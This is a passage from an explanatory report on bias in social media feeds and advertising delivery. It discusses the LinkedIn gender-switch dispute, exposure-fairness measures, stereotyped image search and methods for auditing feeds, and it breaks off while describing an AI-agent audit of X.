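Popularity alone makes individuals unequal, but it doesn't necessarily make groups unequal. When Espín-Noboa and colleagues removed homophily from their model and kept only the tendency to follow popular accounts, individuals' PageRank scores were still moderately unequal, but the minority had its fair share of the top places. Popularity usually disadvantages a group only if the group starts behind or has fewer chances to gain followers.

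*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 24 studies, notes that the loop can also be useful because it can bring a good item to more people. But it is hard to tell whether an item is popular because of its quality or because the system promoted it. The example above assumes that the two groups' posts were equally good, yet a platform that saw only the final 66 percent could easily conclude that the leading group wrote better posts.

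### When women's attention costs more

Advertisers compete for places in feeds, so it costs more to reach people who are in high demand. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found that this can skew who sees an advertisement meant equally for men and women. They ran a Facebook advertisement about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 191 countries, and over 20 percent more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click, so a lack of interest among women does not explain the gap.

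Price is a better explanation. Advertisers prize younger women, especially those aged 25 to 34, according to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute, a Canadian business research centre. This makes them more expensive to reach, so a system trying to get the most views for the money showed the advertisement to more men. Lambrecht and Tucker report the same pattern on other major platforms.

Suppose a thousand views cost $10 for women and $8 for men, and an advertiser has $900. Spending it all on the cheaper views would buy 112,500 views by men and none by women. Spending half on each gender would buy 45,000 views by women and 56,250 by men. To get equal numbers, the advertiser would have to spend $500 on women and $400 on men, which would buy 50,000 views from each. That total of 100,000 is 11 percent lower than the cheapest option provides, so a system told only to maximise views would show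 the ad only to men.

Real campaigns seldom isolate the effect of price. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) studied Google Search advertisements for a US state agency's website for people starting businesses. The agency wanted to reach equal numbers of men and women, but its 2024 campaigns reached disproportionately many users whom Google had labelled male. Price competition is one possible cause, and the researchers also list predictions of who will find an advertisement relevant, which can follow stereotypes, and real differences in how often groups respond. Their comparison of delivery by gender could not separate the three. Google also had no gender label for some users, so the size of the full gap is uncertain.

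### Prejudice in the starting conditions

Each of these mechanisms starts from a difference between groups, and prejudice is often part of the reason for that difference. Dwork and colleagues cite research showing that people accept connection requests from minority members less often. Men's stronger preference for men's photographs on Instagram may partly reflect disregard for women. A group may have fewer followers because earlier users drove its members away. Advertisers may pay more to reach young women because they assume that women do the household shopping. In such cases, the feed carries forward the effects of earlier prejudice without adding any of its own.

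Defenders of the distinction can accept all this and still argue that the cause matters for choosing a remedy. Suppose the 55–45 split in likes came entirely from prejudice, which then vanished. The leading group would still have 66 percent of all likes after five rounds, because the feed would keep favouring the group that was ahead. Dwork and her co-authors likewise conclude in the full version of their paper (2025) that a neutral platform may increase inequality even if people lose all bias towards their own group.

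Training a feed on more considered behaviour, or correcting the labels in its training data, would not change what advertisers pay to reach women. Two other remedies do not require anyone to identify a prejudiced person. An advertiser can split its budget between campaigns aimed at different genders, as Corpus and Koenecke did for the state agency, using a design that also included users without a gender label. Dwork and colleagues propose that professional networks suggest more contacts across groups.

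Continuing prejudice can limit what such remedies achieve. In the friend-of-friend example, the minority made up 20 percent of users but only 10.6 percent of accepted suggestions. If users stopped favouring their own group when accepting suggestions, the figure would rise to 14.6 percent. The rest of the gap would remain at first, because the platform would still draw suggestions from connections people had already made.

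## The view that much of the skew reflects preference or faulty measurement

Sceptics doubt that most of this skew needs a remedy. They argue that some of it reflects differences in what people like, and that some disappears when researchers measure it properly. They add that human editors are biased too, and that a biased program is easier to catch and correct than a biased person.

### Different tastes, different feeds

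Groups differ on average in their languages, jobs and interests, so a feed that gave everyone what they wanted would still differ between groups. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people in one group enjoy posts about gardening, compared with 100 of 1,000 in another. A feed that predicted everyone's taste perfectly would show gardening to three times as many people in the first group. To show it to 200 in each, the platform would have to take it away from 100 people who enjoy it and give it to 100 who don't. Similarly, an author who writes in Polish on a mostly English-speaking platform will have fewer readers, even if nobody has treated that author badly.

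In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) similarly argue that a gap between groups in hiring or college admissions may come from the decision rule, its goal or its data, but may also come from average differences in whatever the rule predicts. They recognize that these differences can themselves result from disadvantage, as when a group's applications are weaker because its schools had less money.

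The argument is most convincing when a system predicts what individuals like. A system with data only on group membership would predict that nobody in the second group likes gardening, and it would be wrong about the 100 who do. With a long record of each person's behaviour, it could identify most of those 100.

Behaviour may not reveal what people want. The World Economic Forum's *This is the strange paradox that stops women from applying for jobs* (2019) reported that women on LinkedIn were 16 percent less likely than men to apply for a job they had viewed. They may have wanted those jobs less or expected rejection. A system that learned only from applications could not distinguish between these two reasons.

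### Why a program may be easier to correct than a person

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who discriminate may lie about it, and that often they don't know why they chose as they did. An editor who has picked ten posts from a hundred cannot make the same choice afresh with only the posters' names changed. Bonezzi (2022) proposes that people overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions because they assume that others think as they do, and that they make this mistake less with algorithms. If so, human editors seem easier to understand than they are.

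Someone with access to a program can rerun it with one fact changed to see whether the result differs, and can check what its builders designed it to predict and which data they gave it. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on pre-trial detention in New York, which found that an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk could in principle have let judges jail 42 percent fewer people without any increase in crime. Black and Hispanic defendants would have benefited most. Feeds are a harder case because nobody has an equally clear measure of which post was the right one to show.

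According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021), LinkedIn's job recommendation system ranked candidates partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or answer a recruiter. It put forward more men than women because men were often more aggressive in seeking new jobs. LinkedIn discovered this and built a second program to counteract it. This supports the claim that programs can be corrected, but it weakens the argument from preference, because LinkedIn did not treat the difference in behaviour as a good enough reason to put forward fewer women.

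The advantage depends on access, however, and outsiders currently cannot rerun most feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to store their training data and the other parts of their algorithms for examination. They warn that discrimination could become even harder to detect without such safeguards.

Software may also help people notice their own prejudices. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, found that participants saw more bias by race, gender and age in the decisions of algorithms trained on their choices than in the choices themselves. The effect remained when the researchers showed participants their own ratings and falsely said that an algorithm had made them. It also held when participants could earn a cash bonus for judging bias as another participant had, according to Boston University's *Algorithms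 help people see and correct their biases, study shows*. Women and Black participants showed it too. Participants were also more willing to correct a decision for bias if they thought an algorithm had made it.

Participants saw about as much bias in other people's decisions as in the algorithms', so they overlooked their own bias rather than being especially suspicious of software. This counts against a reading sceptics could give the result, that people blame software for their own prejudices. Participants also judged a set of decisions, whereas someone scrolling through a feed sees only their own results and cannot easily spot a pattern across groups.

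### The LinkedIn dispute

In 2025 a number of women tried to test from outside the company whether LinkedIn's feed would treat them differently if they changed one fact about themselves. The trend grew out of a comparison between people, in which Jane Evans and Cindy Gallop, an entrepreneur whose LinkedIn reach had fallen sharply that year, asked two men to publish the same post at the same time as they did. Rosseinsky reports in *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn* that the men's posts reached more people, although the women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400. Telford reports in *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* that Gallop's post reached about 800 people, less than 1 percent of her followers.

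Other women then changed their own profiles. *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (Hinchliffe, 2025) describes three of the results below, and Telford and Rosseinsky describe the rest. An impression is one appearance of a post on someone's screen.

| Person | What she changed | What she reported |
|---|---|---|
| Megan Cornish | Gender, profile text and the wording of posts, for a week | Impressions at least quadrupled |
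| Lucy Ferguson | Name, for 24 hours | Impressions up 818% on the previous seven days |
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | People reached up 220% |
| Felice Ayling | Gender setting only, for about three months | Impressions more than doubled |
| Nicole Ratcliffe | Gender, name and photograph, for 48 hours | Reach rose |
| Rachel Maron | Pronouns, then gender setting a week later | Reposted material went from under 150 impressions to 30,717 |
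| Cass Cooper | Profile presented as a white man's, then as a Black man's | Reach fell, then fell further |

Telford also looked through hundreds of posts and comments about the trend and found women and men who had tried a switch and seen no meaningful change.

LinkedIn denied that gender was the cause. Sakshi Jain, its head of responsible AI, wrote that the company's systems decide how visible a post is using signals such as a person's position, industry, network and activity, not age, race or gender. She added that LinkedIn's teams had tested some of the posts in question and found that gender and pronouns had not influenced how widely they spread, as quoted in Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?*

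### What else changed

Most of the women changed more than the gender on their profiles. Cornish asked ChatGPT to make her profile sound more masculine, and it replaced words such as "communicator" with phrases about driving growth. She also had it reword old posts that had done badly. Ferguson compared a single day with a week, so one popular post could account for the rise. As the trend spread, posts about it may have drawn extra readers to the people taking part.

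Rewording alone probably did not quadruple Cornish's audience. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored nearly a million LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for signs of AI writing. Among posts by the same author, engagement was 1.5 percent higher for each 0.1 increase in the score. If that held along the whole scale, a fully AI-written post would get about 16 percent more engagement than one with no AI writing. But the study measured AI writing in general rather than masculine wording, and counted reactions and comments rather than impressions.

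Readers' bias could explain some of the results. People who saw "Nick" instead of "Nicole" above Ratcliffe's posts might have been more likely to react, and the feed would then have shown the posts more widely without using gender as a signal. But readers could not have reacted to a change in the gender setting alone, so Taylor's and Ayling's reports are the hardest to reconcile with LinkedIn's denial. If their increases were not due to chance or ordinary growth, something in LinkedIn's systems must have responded to the setting. Ayling had forgotten that she had changed it, so she is unlikely to have written differently because of it. However, she was looking back over three months, and she called her test "in no way scientific".

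Cooper, who is Black, had suspected that white women's results would not hold for everyone. Her reach fell as soon as she posed as a white man, which doesn't fit a simple preference for men or for white men. Some trials lasted only a day, so chance could explain both the drops in her reach and the increases other women saw.

### How chance can look like a pattern

Suppose that reach doubles by chance in one week out of ten and that 1,000 people try the switch for a week. Even if gender has no effect, 100 of them will see their reach double. If 60 of those 100 write about it, but only 45 of the other 900 do, then 57 percent of the published reports will describe a doubling, even if everyone reports truthfully.

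The people most tempted to make the switch are those whose reach has recently dropped. Someone who normally gets 1,000 impressions a week and switches after a week with 400 will see a 150 percent rise just by returning to normal. But several of the women had noticed declines over months, and a long decline is less likely to reverse by itself in the week of the switch.

Reach on LinkedIn varies a great deal. The median post in Wu and colleagues' collection got 66 reactions and 5 comments, while the most popular 1 percent each got at least 5,074 reactions and comments combined. Those figures compare different authors, but reach also varies among one person's posts. In September 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias complained that a post sharing a colleague's article had received 65 of the 10,200 impressions his posts got that week, and he blamed the algorithm (Matias, 2026).

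Comparing the same post by different people, as Gallop and Evans did, does not remove this variation. For *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) collected 64,853 sets of posts from Bluesky, where anyone can build a feed for others to use. Each set contained identical text posted by different authors within two hours of each other. In a third of the sets, one copy was in a feed's top 50 and another was not. When an author new to a feed had more followers than one whose posts had already appeared there, the newcomer's copy still did worse 74 percent of the time. The researchers did not compare men with women, and an author's history on a feed could itself reflect earlier bias.

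### What a fair test would need

A fair test would recruit volunteers before anyone knew their results and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would change only the gender setting on their LinkedIn profiles, another would also change the name and photograph, and the third would change nothing. The researchers would track all three groups over the same weeks, decide in advance what to measure, and publish every result. Testing Cooper's suspicion would require enough Black participants to analyze their results separately. Volunteers who know they have switched may still post differently. Only LinkedIn could avoid this problem, by varying the setting its systems receive without telling anyone.

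Such a test can be small. Suppose that weekly changes in reach follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that reach at least doubles in one week out of ten. A test with about a dozen people in each group would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true doubling. Detecting a true rise of 20 percent with the same chance would take about 140 people in each group.

The researchers would also have to count people rather than posts. For *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) recorded the views of 2,753 videos by 67 political accounts every hour for almost four weeks. When they treated each hourly count as a separate observation, one side of a dispute appeared to get less reach, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. When they used one figure per account, they found no significant gap on any topic. They then assigned accounts to sides at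 random, so that no real difference could exist. The hourly method still produced a significant gap 95 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the account method.

That result casts doubt on the apparent gap but does not prove that TikTok is even-handed. The comparison of accounts supporting and opposing Donald Trump included only 31 accounts, and its margin of error is wide enough that a randomly chosen pro-Trump account could still outperform a randomly chosen anti-Trump one about three times in four.

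No outside researcher appears to have published a controlled test of LinkedIn's feed since the dispute. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) audited a different system, the tool recruiters use to find candidates. A columnist for the property news site Inman (2026) tried the switch but did not yet have meaningful data after a week.

LinkedIn has the means to run a test itself. Kahn (2020), in *LinkedIn tries to improve equality across its site*, reported that the company had begun checking every change to its service for harm to minority groups. Saint-Jacques (2020), in *Responsible Design through Experimentation*, describes a method for measuring inequality in randomised experiments, which LinkedIn had applied to thousands of its own. However, LinkedIn has rebuilt its feed since 2025, so a test now would not settle what happened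 that year. The company wrote in a blog post, quoted by VentureBeat, that the new ranking model never uses demographic attributes and undergoes regular audits.

### What a gender-blind ranking leaves open

LinkedIn's feed could favour men even if the company's denial is accurate, because position, industry and network can act as proxies for gender. *Gender Gaps in Online Social Connectivity, Promotion and Relocation Reports on LinkedIn* uses data on almost 10 million users working in information technology in Britain and the United States. Women in this group were less likely than men to have connections to Big Tech companies, so a ranking that rewarded such connections would give men an advantage. LinkedIn has not made public whether its ranking does this.

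Switching the gender setting cannot reveal this kind of bias, because a woman who switches it keeps the same job, contacts and history. A fair test that found no effect would support what LinkedIn said about the setting, but women as a group might still get less exposure than men for equally good posts.

Ignoring gender can even make bias harder to correct. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. Only an algorithm with information about race could learn that those students do better at college than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. A feed might similarly need information about gender to correct for readers undervaluing women's posts. LinkedIn uses such information in its internal checks. But Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* that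 several definitions of fairness are incompatible, so a feed that passes one check may fail another.

The argument from preference also depends on feeds following what people want. In the 2020 Facebook audits, News Feed favoured users' own group more than those users' ratings would explain.

Feeds may also change people's tastes. If a feed rarely shows gardening to the second group, some people who would have taken it up never will. A survey a year later might find 80 gardening enthusiasts in that group instead of 100, and the feed's predictions would look as accurate as ever. Some experimental evidence suggests that biased software can change people's judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, working with an accurate algorithm made participants more accurate, and working with a biased one made them more biased by the same amount.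 Yet they thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less. The experiments did not involve feeds, so they don't show how far months of scrolling would change what someone likes.

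## When unequal exposure is unfair or harmful

People who disagree about bias in feeds are often measuring different things. In the LinkedIn dispute, women counted how many people saw their posts, while the company described which signals its ranking used, and both accounts could be accurate. A feed can also divide attention very unequally among authors and still give every viewer what they want. That inequality may be unfair by one standard and fair by another, and any harm depends on what viewers and authors lose.

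### Measuring exposure by rank

Researchers usually estimate a post's exposure from its place in the list, because attention falls as people scroll. A common formula is:

exposure = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

The post in first place gets an exposure of 1, the third gets 0.5, and the sixth gets 0.36. The table below applies the formula to six posts, three from each of two groups of authors. It adapts an example about job applicants from *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018).

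| Rank | Authors' group | Share of viewers who want the post | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 82% | 1.00 |
| 2 | A | 81% | 0.63 |
| 3 | A | 80% | 0.50 |
| 4 | B | 79% | 0.43 |
| 5 | B | 78% | 0.39 |
| 6 | B | 77% | 0.36 |

Group A's posts are on average only three percentage points more popular than group B's, but they get an average exposure of 0.71, about 1.8 times group B's 0.39. Singh and Joachims describe group B's loss as 30 percent, but by their formula it is 45 percent.

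The result depends on how quickly attention is assumed to fall with rank. If exposure were 1 divided by rank, group A would get three times as much as group B from the same order. A platform can measure the actual drop in attention by randomly reordering posts and recording which ones people look at. Small technical choices also affect the result. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) criticises one measure for giving the last post on a list zero exposure, as if nobody had been shown it.

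### Three standards of fairness

The simplest standard is equal exposure by group:

average exposure of A = average exposure of B

No fixed order of these six posts achieves this, but a feed can do so by alternating between two orders. Half the time it shows A, B, A, B, A, B, and half the time it shows B, A, B, A, B, A. Each group then has an average exposure of 0.55. If the feed's value to viewers is the sum of each post's appeal multiplied by its exposure, alternating lowers that value by only 0.4 percent.

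A second standard, which Singh and Joachims favour when small differences in relevance produce large differences in exposure, makes exposure proportional to merit:

average exposure of A / average merit of A = average exposure of B / average merit of B

They call this "disparate treatment", which has a different meaning in discrimination law. If merit is the share of viewers who want a post, group A deserves 81/78 (about 1.04) times as much exposure as group B. The feed would put group A first about 57 percent of the time.

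These two standards give nearly the same result here because the groups' posts are almost equally popular. If only 40 percent of viewers wanted group B's posts, the second standard would give group A about twice as much exposure as group B. The original order, which gives A 1.8 times as much, would be unfair to B by the first standard and slightly unfair to A by the second. Equal exposure would also lower the value of the feed more. In an extreme case that Singh and Joachims describe, only 1 to 3 percent of viewers want group B's posts, and equal exposure lowers the value of the feed by 21 percent.

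The third standard concerns viewers. It asks whether the feed works as well for one group of viewers as for another:

average service to viewers in group X = average service to viewers in group Y

*User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) measures service to an individual viewer as the value of the feed they get divided by the value of the best feed the platform could have given them. Dividing by the best possible feed keeps a viewer from looking badly served just because they like very little.

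### How the standards conflict

Suppose the six posts have 100 viewers. Eighty belong to a majority, and each has a 95 percent chance of wanting any post from group A and a 75 percent chance of wanting any from group B. The other 20 belong to a minority, and their chances are 25 percent for group A and 90 percent for group B. Averaged over all 100 viewers, the chances are still 81 percent for group A and 78 percent for group B.

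| What the feed does | Exposure of A | Exposure of B | Service to majority | Service to minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts A first for everyone | 0.71 | 0.39 | 100% | 72% |
| Gives each viewer their favourite order | 0.65 | 0.46 | 100% | 100% |
| Makes exposure proportional to merit | 0.56 | 0.54 | 97.8% | 100% |
| Makes exposure equal | 0.55 | 0.55 | 97.5% | 100% |

Putting A first for everyone fails all three standards. Each of the other arrangements meets one and fails the other two. To make exposure equal, the feed has to put B first for 50 viewers, so 30 members of the majority each get an order they like less and lose nearly 7 percent of the feed's value. The platform could restore equal service by also giving about two minority viewers a worse order, but that would not help any viewer.

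Equal exposure and equal service would no longer conflict if the two groups of viewers were the same size. Giving everyone their favourite order would then give both groups of authors an exposure of 0.55. The proportional standard would still fail, because group B's posts would now be more popular on average, at 82.5 percent against 60. Greenwood and colleagues call fairness "free" when protecting authors harms viewers little or not at all. They prove that, in a population with two opposite sets of tastes, guaranteeing exposure for the worst-off item harms viewers less as the population approaches an even split. When they built a test recommender for scientific preprints, groups of readers with similar interests faced a steeper trade-off than more varied groups.

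Their theory also suggests that a rule guaranteeing exposure to every item may fill new users' recommendations with the items that are least popular overall. When the platform doesn't know what someone likes, showing them these items appears to do little harm. In the preprint data, readers the system knew little about did get poor recommendations, but the guarantee did not make those recommendations worse on average.

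A feed can also be fair between groups but unequal within them. In the alternating feed, the top post from each group has an average exposure of 0.82, and the third has 0.37. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) separates these two kinds of inequality. It also points out that measures which compare exposure with a target can rank the same recommendations differently when the target changes. Choosing a measure is therefore partly a choice about what authors are owed, and Singh and Joachims don't think one answer suits every use. They suggest that a library book has little claim to be noticed and a job applicant has a stronger one. Most posts probably fall between the two, and a post by someone who earns a living on the platform is closer to the applicant.

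### What clicks reveal about merit

A platform cannot observe a post's merit, so it usually infers merit from clicks and other engagement. If viewers' prejudice lowers the number of clicks, it also lowers the measured merit. This weakens the case for making exposure proportional to merit, which to many people sounds fairer than equal exposure because it rewards good posts.

The hurried users in the earlier example valued own-group and out-group posts equally but clicked on 18.2 percent of the first and 15.4 percent of the second. A feed that treated clicks as merit would give the out-group's posts 15 percent less exposure and still pass the proportional test. Equal exposure would correct this, but it would also ignore any real difference in how much viewers valued the posts. Singh and Joachims recognise that the three-point gap in their own example could exist because 3 percent of employers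 are biased against women, but they leave that problem aside.

The organisers of a 2019 research competition on fair ranking wanted to reduce the advantage that prestigious authors had in searches for academic papers, but they judged relevance by clicks. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (2020) acknowledges that readers probably clicked on some papers because they recognised the authors.

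Clicks may be a poor guide to relevance even when users aren't prejudiced. Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, simulated users who clicked according to an item's relevance and its place on the list, then trained a model to infer relevance from the clicks. They used three collections of 50,000 items each, two of them artificial. The inferred scores were stable and higher on average for more relevant items, but they correlated only weakly with individual items' true scores (0.09, 0.23 and 0.27). If a feed gave exposure in proportion to such scores, a particular author would often get too much or too little.

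The averages for whole groups were much more accurate. In the one collection where the groups differed, the ratio between them was 1.04, and the model estimated 1.02. This is only partly reassuring because the simulated users had no prejudice against either group. Balagopalan and colleagues also ask whose idea of merit the scores represent. An employer may want a candidate who will stay for years, while the candidate may want to be seen by employers likely to make an offer.

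Even with perfect data, the designer would have to choose how to define merit. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) allows it to be any function of relevance. With the six posts, squaring relevance raises group A's fair advantage from 1.04 to 1.08. Raising relevance to the sixteenth power increases the advantage to about 1.8, which makes the original order fair. This definition can't be ruled out mathematically, so someone has to argue whether being slightly more popular entitles an author to nearly twice the attention.

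### What stereotyped pictures do to viewers

All three standards concern how much attention posts get or how well they suit viewers, not how they portray people. The clearest evidence that portrayals can harm viewers' judgement comes from image search.

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each of 37 countries, and later did the same for 52. Men made up a larger share of the first 100 results in countries with greater gender inequality, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.50. This is consistent with search results reflecting the societies around them, though comparing countries cannot establish the cause.

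In one experiment, 130 Americans saw pictures of people in four unfamiliar jobs, such as peruker, an old word for a wigmaker. For some jobs, 90 percent of the pictures were of men, and for others, half were. Participants then judged whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job. They picked the woman 31 percent of the time after seeing mostly men, compared with 58 percent after seeing balanced pictures. When choosing between a man and a woman for the job, they were also about 25 percentage points more likely to choose the woman after seeing balanced pictures than after seeing mostly men.

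Most of that difference came from the balanced pictures. Participants already assumed that the workers were men, and the mostly male pictures barely changed that assumption. In a second experiment, with 137 people, a set of pictures that was 90 percent men strengthened the assumption, and a set that was 70 percent women reversed it.

Someone who knows nothing about wigmaking and sees pictures of nine men and one woman can reasonably guess that most wigmakers are men. Choosing the male applicant is harder to defend, because the proportion of men in a profession doesn't indicate which of two people would do the job better. But the choice was hypothetical, and participants made it immediately after seeing the pictures. *Representativeness and face-ism* describes an earlier experiment by Kay in which image results shifted people's estimates of the gender balance in occupations by only about 7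 percent.

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 occupations and social roles and paid people to label the faces. For the 685 occupations they matched to American census data, the average share of men was about 54 percent in the census and 57.5 percent in the images. On average, news text associated the same occupations with neither gender.

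In one experiment, 423 Americans used Google to look for either pictures or written descriptions of 22 occupations, or for unrelated things such as apples. They then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women. On a scale from 0 to 1, the associations were 0.06 stronger among people who had looked for pictures than in either of the other groups. The effect was small on average but much larger for some jobs. For example, people who had looked for descriptions of modelling rated the job 0.32 towards the female end, while people who had looked for pictures rated it 0.62. The researchers also tested implicit bias, but consider those results only suggestive.

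*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other sites. Women appeared younger than men on all of these sites, although the American census shows no clear age difference between working men and women. In an experiment with 459 people, those who found and uploaded a picture of a woman in an occupation estimated the average age of people in that occupation to be 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man.

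That figure overstates the effect of the pictures. Participants picked the pictures themselves, and those who already thought of a job as young and female may have been more likely to pick a woman. A control group that had seen no pictures of the jobs also gave ages 2.15 years lower for occupations they considered mostly female. Searching for pictures widened that gap by 0.84 years, which is a better estimate of the effect.

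### From search results to feeds

Nearly all of this evidence is about search, so it cannot show whether feeds affect beliefs more or less than search results do. Feeds might affect beliefs less, because people who search have asked a question and may treat the results as an answer, while people scrolling through a feed see pictures they didn't ask for, mixed with posts by friends. Feeds might also affect beliefs more, because people see them every day for years.

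Rathee, Banker and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms propagate gender bias in the marketplace*, showed that a language model trained on billions of web pages associated women more than men with unflattering traits, such as being impulsive. To test whether advertisements followed the same pattern, they ran Facebook advertisements for an astrologer in two versions, one with a positive trait and one with a negative trait, and aimed neither at a particular gender. They describe this test in a later summary, *Algorithms are Propagating Bias* (2025).

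| Goal of the campaign | Delivered to women, positive trait | Delivered to women, negative trait |
|---|---|---|
| Not optimised for clicks | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Optimised for clicks | 54.8% | 70.5% |

The gap grew from 2.4 to 15.7 percentage points when Facebook tried to get more clicks. Rathee and colleagues conclude that consumers help reinforce the stereotype by clicking. The larger gap fits that explanation, but the delivery figures alone can't separate the effect of women's actual clicks from that of Facebook's predictions about them. In another of their studies, 87 people opened new shopping accounts and searched for the same products. Independent raters associated the products shown to women with more negative traits, and women chose more of those products. Both studies found stereotyped delivery, but neither measured whether it changed how women saw themselves or how others saw them.

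*We're not all construction workers* (2024) interviewed 19 Latinx TikTok users and surveyed 59. Participants had deliberately built feeds that affirmed their identity, but violent and stereotyped videos kept appearing in them, as did videos that made assumptions about which language participants spoke. The study is too small to show how common this experience is.

### Creators who believe a feed suppresses them

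Many creators believe that feeds hide their posts because of who they are. In *Algorithmic folk theories and identity*, Karizat and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 American TikTok users, who thought the For You feed suppressed posts related to race, body size, appearance, disability, class, LGBTQ identity and political causes. They named this belief the "Identity Strainer Theory". *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* builds on it with the experiences of Black femme creators, and describes a platform that pushes them into a few stereotyped narratives. Their complaint is partly about which of their posts succeed, so their total views might show no loss.

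Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed 627 people in Britain who had posted on TikTok. Respondents from marginalised groups often felt that the platform had removed or suppressed posts that broke none of its rules. In an earlier American survey they describe, conservative users complained as strongly as Black and trans users that platforms often removed their posts. The conservative users typically reported removals for breaking rules on hate speech or misinformation, while Black and trans users more often reported losing posts that followed the rules.

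That distinction is useful because a high removal rate is not unfair if the removed posts broke reasonable rules. But the distinction relies on people's own accounts of their posts. Suppression is even harder to report accurately, because a platform may reduce a video's reach without telling its creator. Ungless and colleagues gave respondents "very few views" as an example of a possible sign of suppression, but a video may also get few views because it is dull. Surveys can also miss suppression, since a creator whose video the platform has hidden may conclude that nobody liked it.

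Some of these beliefs have turned out to be right. The TikTok rules that journalists published in 2019 and 2020 limited videos because of disability, appearance and signs of poverty, which cover several of the traits the interviewees listed. But the leaks came out before the interview study did, so participants may have been repeating the news rather than detecting suppression themselves. The leaked rules hardly mentioned race, so they can't confirm the interviewees' belief about it.

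Beliefs about suppression can do harm even when mistaken. Ungless and colleagues cite research showing that such beliefs change how people use a platform, and they warn that creators who feel unfairly censored may become alienated. A creator who expects a feed to bury videos about being gay may stop making them, and viewers who would have liked those videos then miss out, as they would if the platform had removed them. None of these studies measured how many views or how much income creators had lost.

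## How feeds are audited and what each method can show

A creator who suspects that a feed is hiding her posts can see only her own view counts. Finding out whether a feed treats groups differently requires comparing many feeds. Researchers usually do this with black-box access, which means they can't see the ranking model or its data, but can control some of what goes into the system and record what comes out.

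### Five ways to compare feeds

The main methods differ in how much the researchers control.

| Method | What researchers hold fixed | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited users show their feeds | The person, if they compare a feed with the same user's ratings | People who decline, and what the feed would show if one trait changed |
| Data donation | Very little, since they observe feeds as they happened | What donors wanted to see, and people who don't donate |
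| Scripted sock-puppet accounts | The rules for what each account clicks and watches | Most of the variety in human behaviour |
| Accounts run by AI agents | The instructions for reacting to posts | Whether real people would react the same way |
| Experiments inside the platform | Everything, on average, except the change under test | Whatever the company chooses not to test or publish |

Audits that use recruited users or data donation capture real behaviour, including years of history that a new account lacks. The 2020 Facebook audits used recruited users. AlgorithmWatch's Instagram study used data donation, in which volunteers let researchers record what their feeds show. Data donation can cover months without an interviewer.

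Researchers can also run their own accounts, called sock puppets, which gives them more control but less realism. A scripted account might watch ten chosen videos and then click at random, while an AI agent can react to posts that nobody anticipated. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) used a language model to run 68 accounts. On the first day, each account searched for its assigned topic and watched matching videos. For the next 9 or 15 days, it watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos in its For You feed and skipped the rest.

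Most combinations of topic and viewpoint had only four accounts in each version of the test. For American politics, the feed drifted in the opposite direction from what earlier TikTok audits had reported. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may explain this, but the accounts, the dates and possibly the algorithm had also changed.

Platforms can avoid many of these problems by randomly giving users different versions of a feed. The users who get each version are then alike on average in traits, behaviour and history. A company cannot randomly assign anyone's race, but it can hide a data field from the model or change the ranking and see which groups gain. Advertisers can also run pairs of advertisements that differ in one respect and compare who sees each one.

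### Separating a trait from behaviour

A viewer's trait and behaviour usually change together. If women and men follow different accounts and watch different videos, a difference between their feeds does not show whether the system responded to their gender or to what they did. In this hypothetical example, the figures are the share of football posts in a feed:

| Name on the account | Behaves like the average man | Behaves like the average woman |
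|---|---|---|
| A man's | 10% | 7% |
| A woman's | 9% | 6% |

A study that compares typical men with typical women would find 10 and 6 percent, a gap of four points. Researchers need the other two figures to see that one point comes from the name and three from behaviour. They can rarely find real people who fit those two cases, but they can create accounts that do.

The three points may matter too, because behaviour can be a proxy for gender. Holding behaviour fixed, like switching the gender setting on LinkedIn, tests only how the system responds to the displayed trait.

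### Fourteen personas on X

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of X designed to separate the effects of users' traits from the effects of their behaviour. The researchers used US census data and Pew Research Center surveys to write 14 personas, each with an age, gender, location, race, education and political type. Each persona became a fixed set of instructions for GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024.

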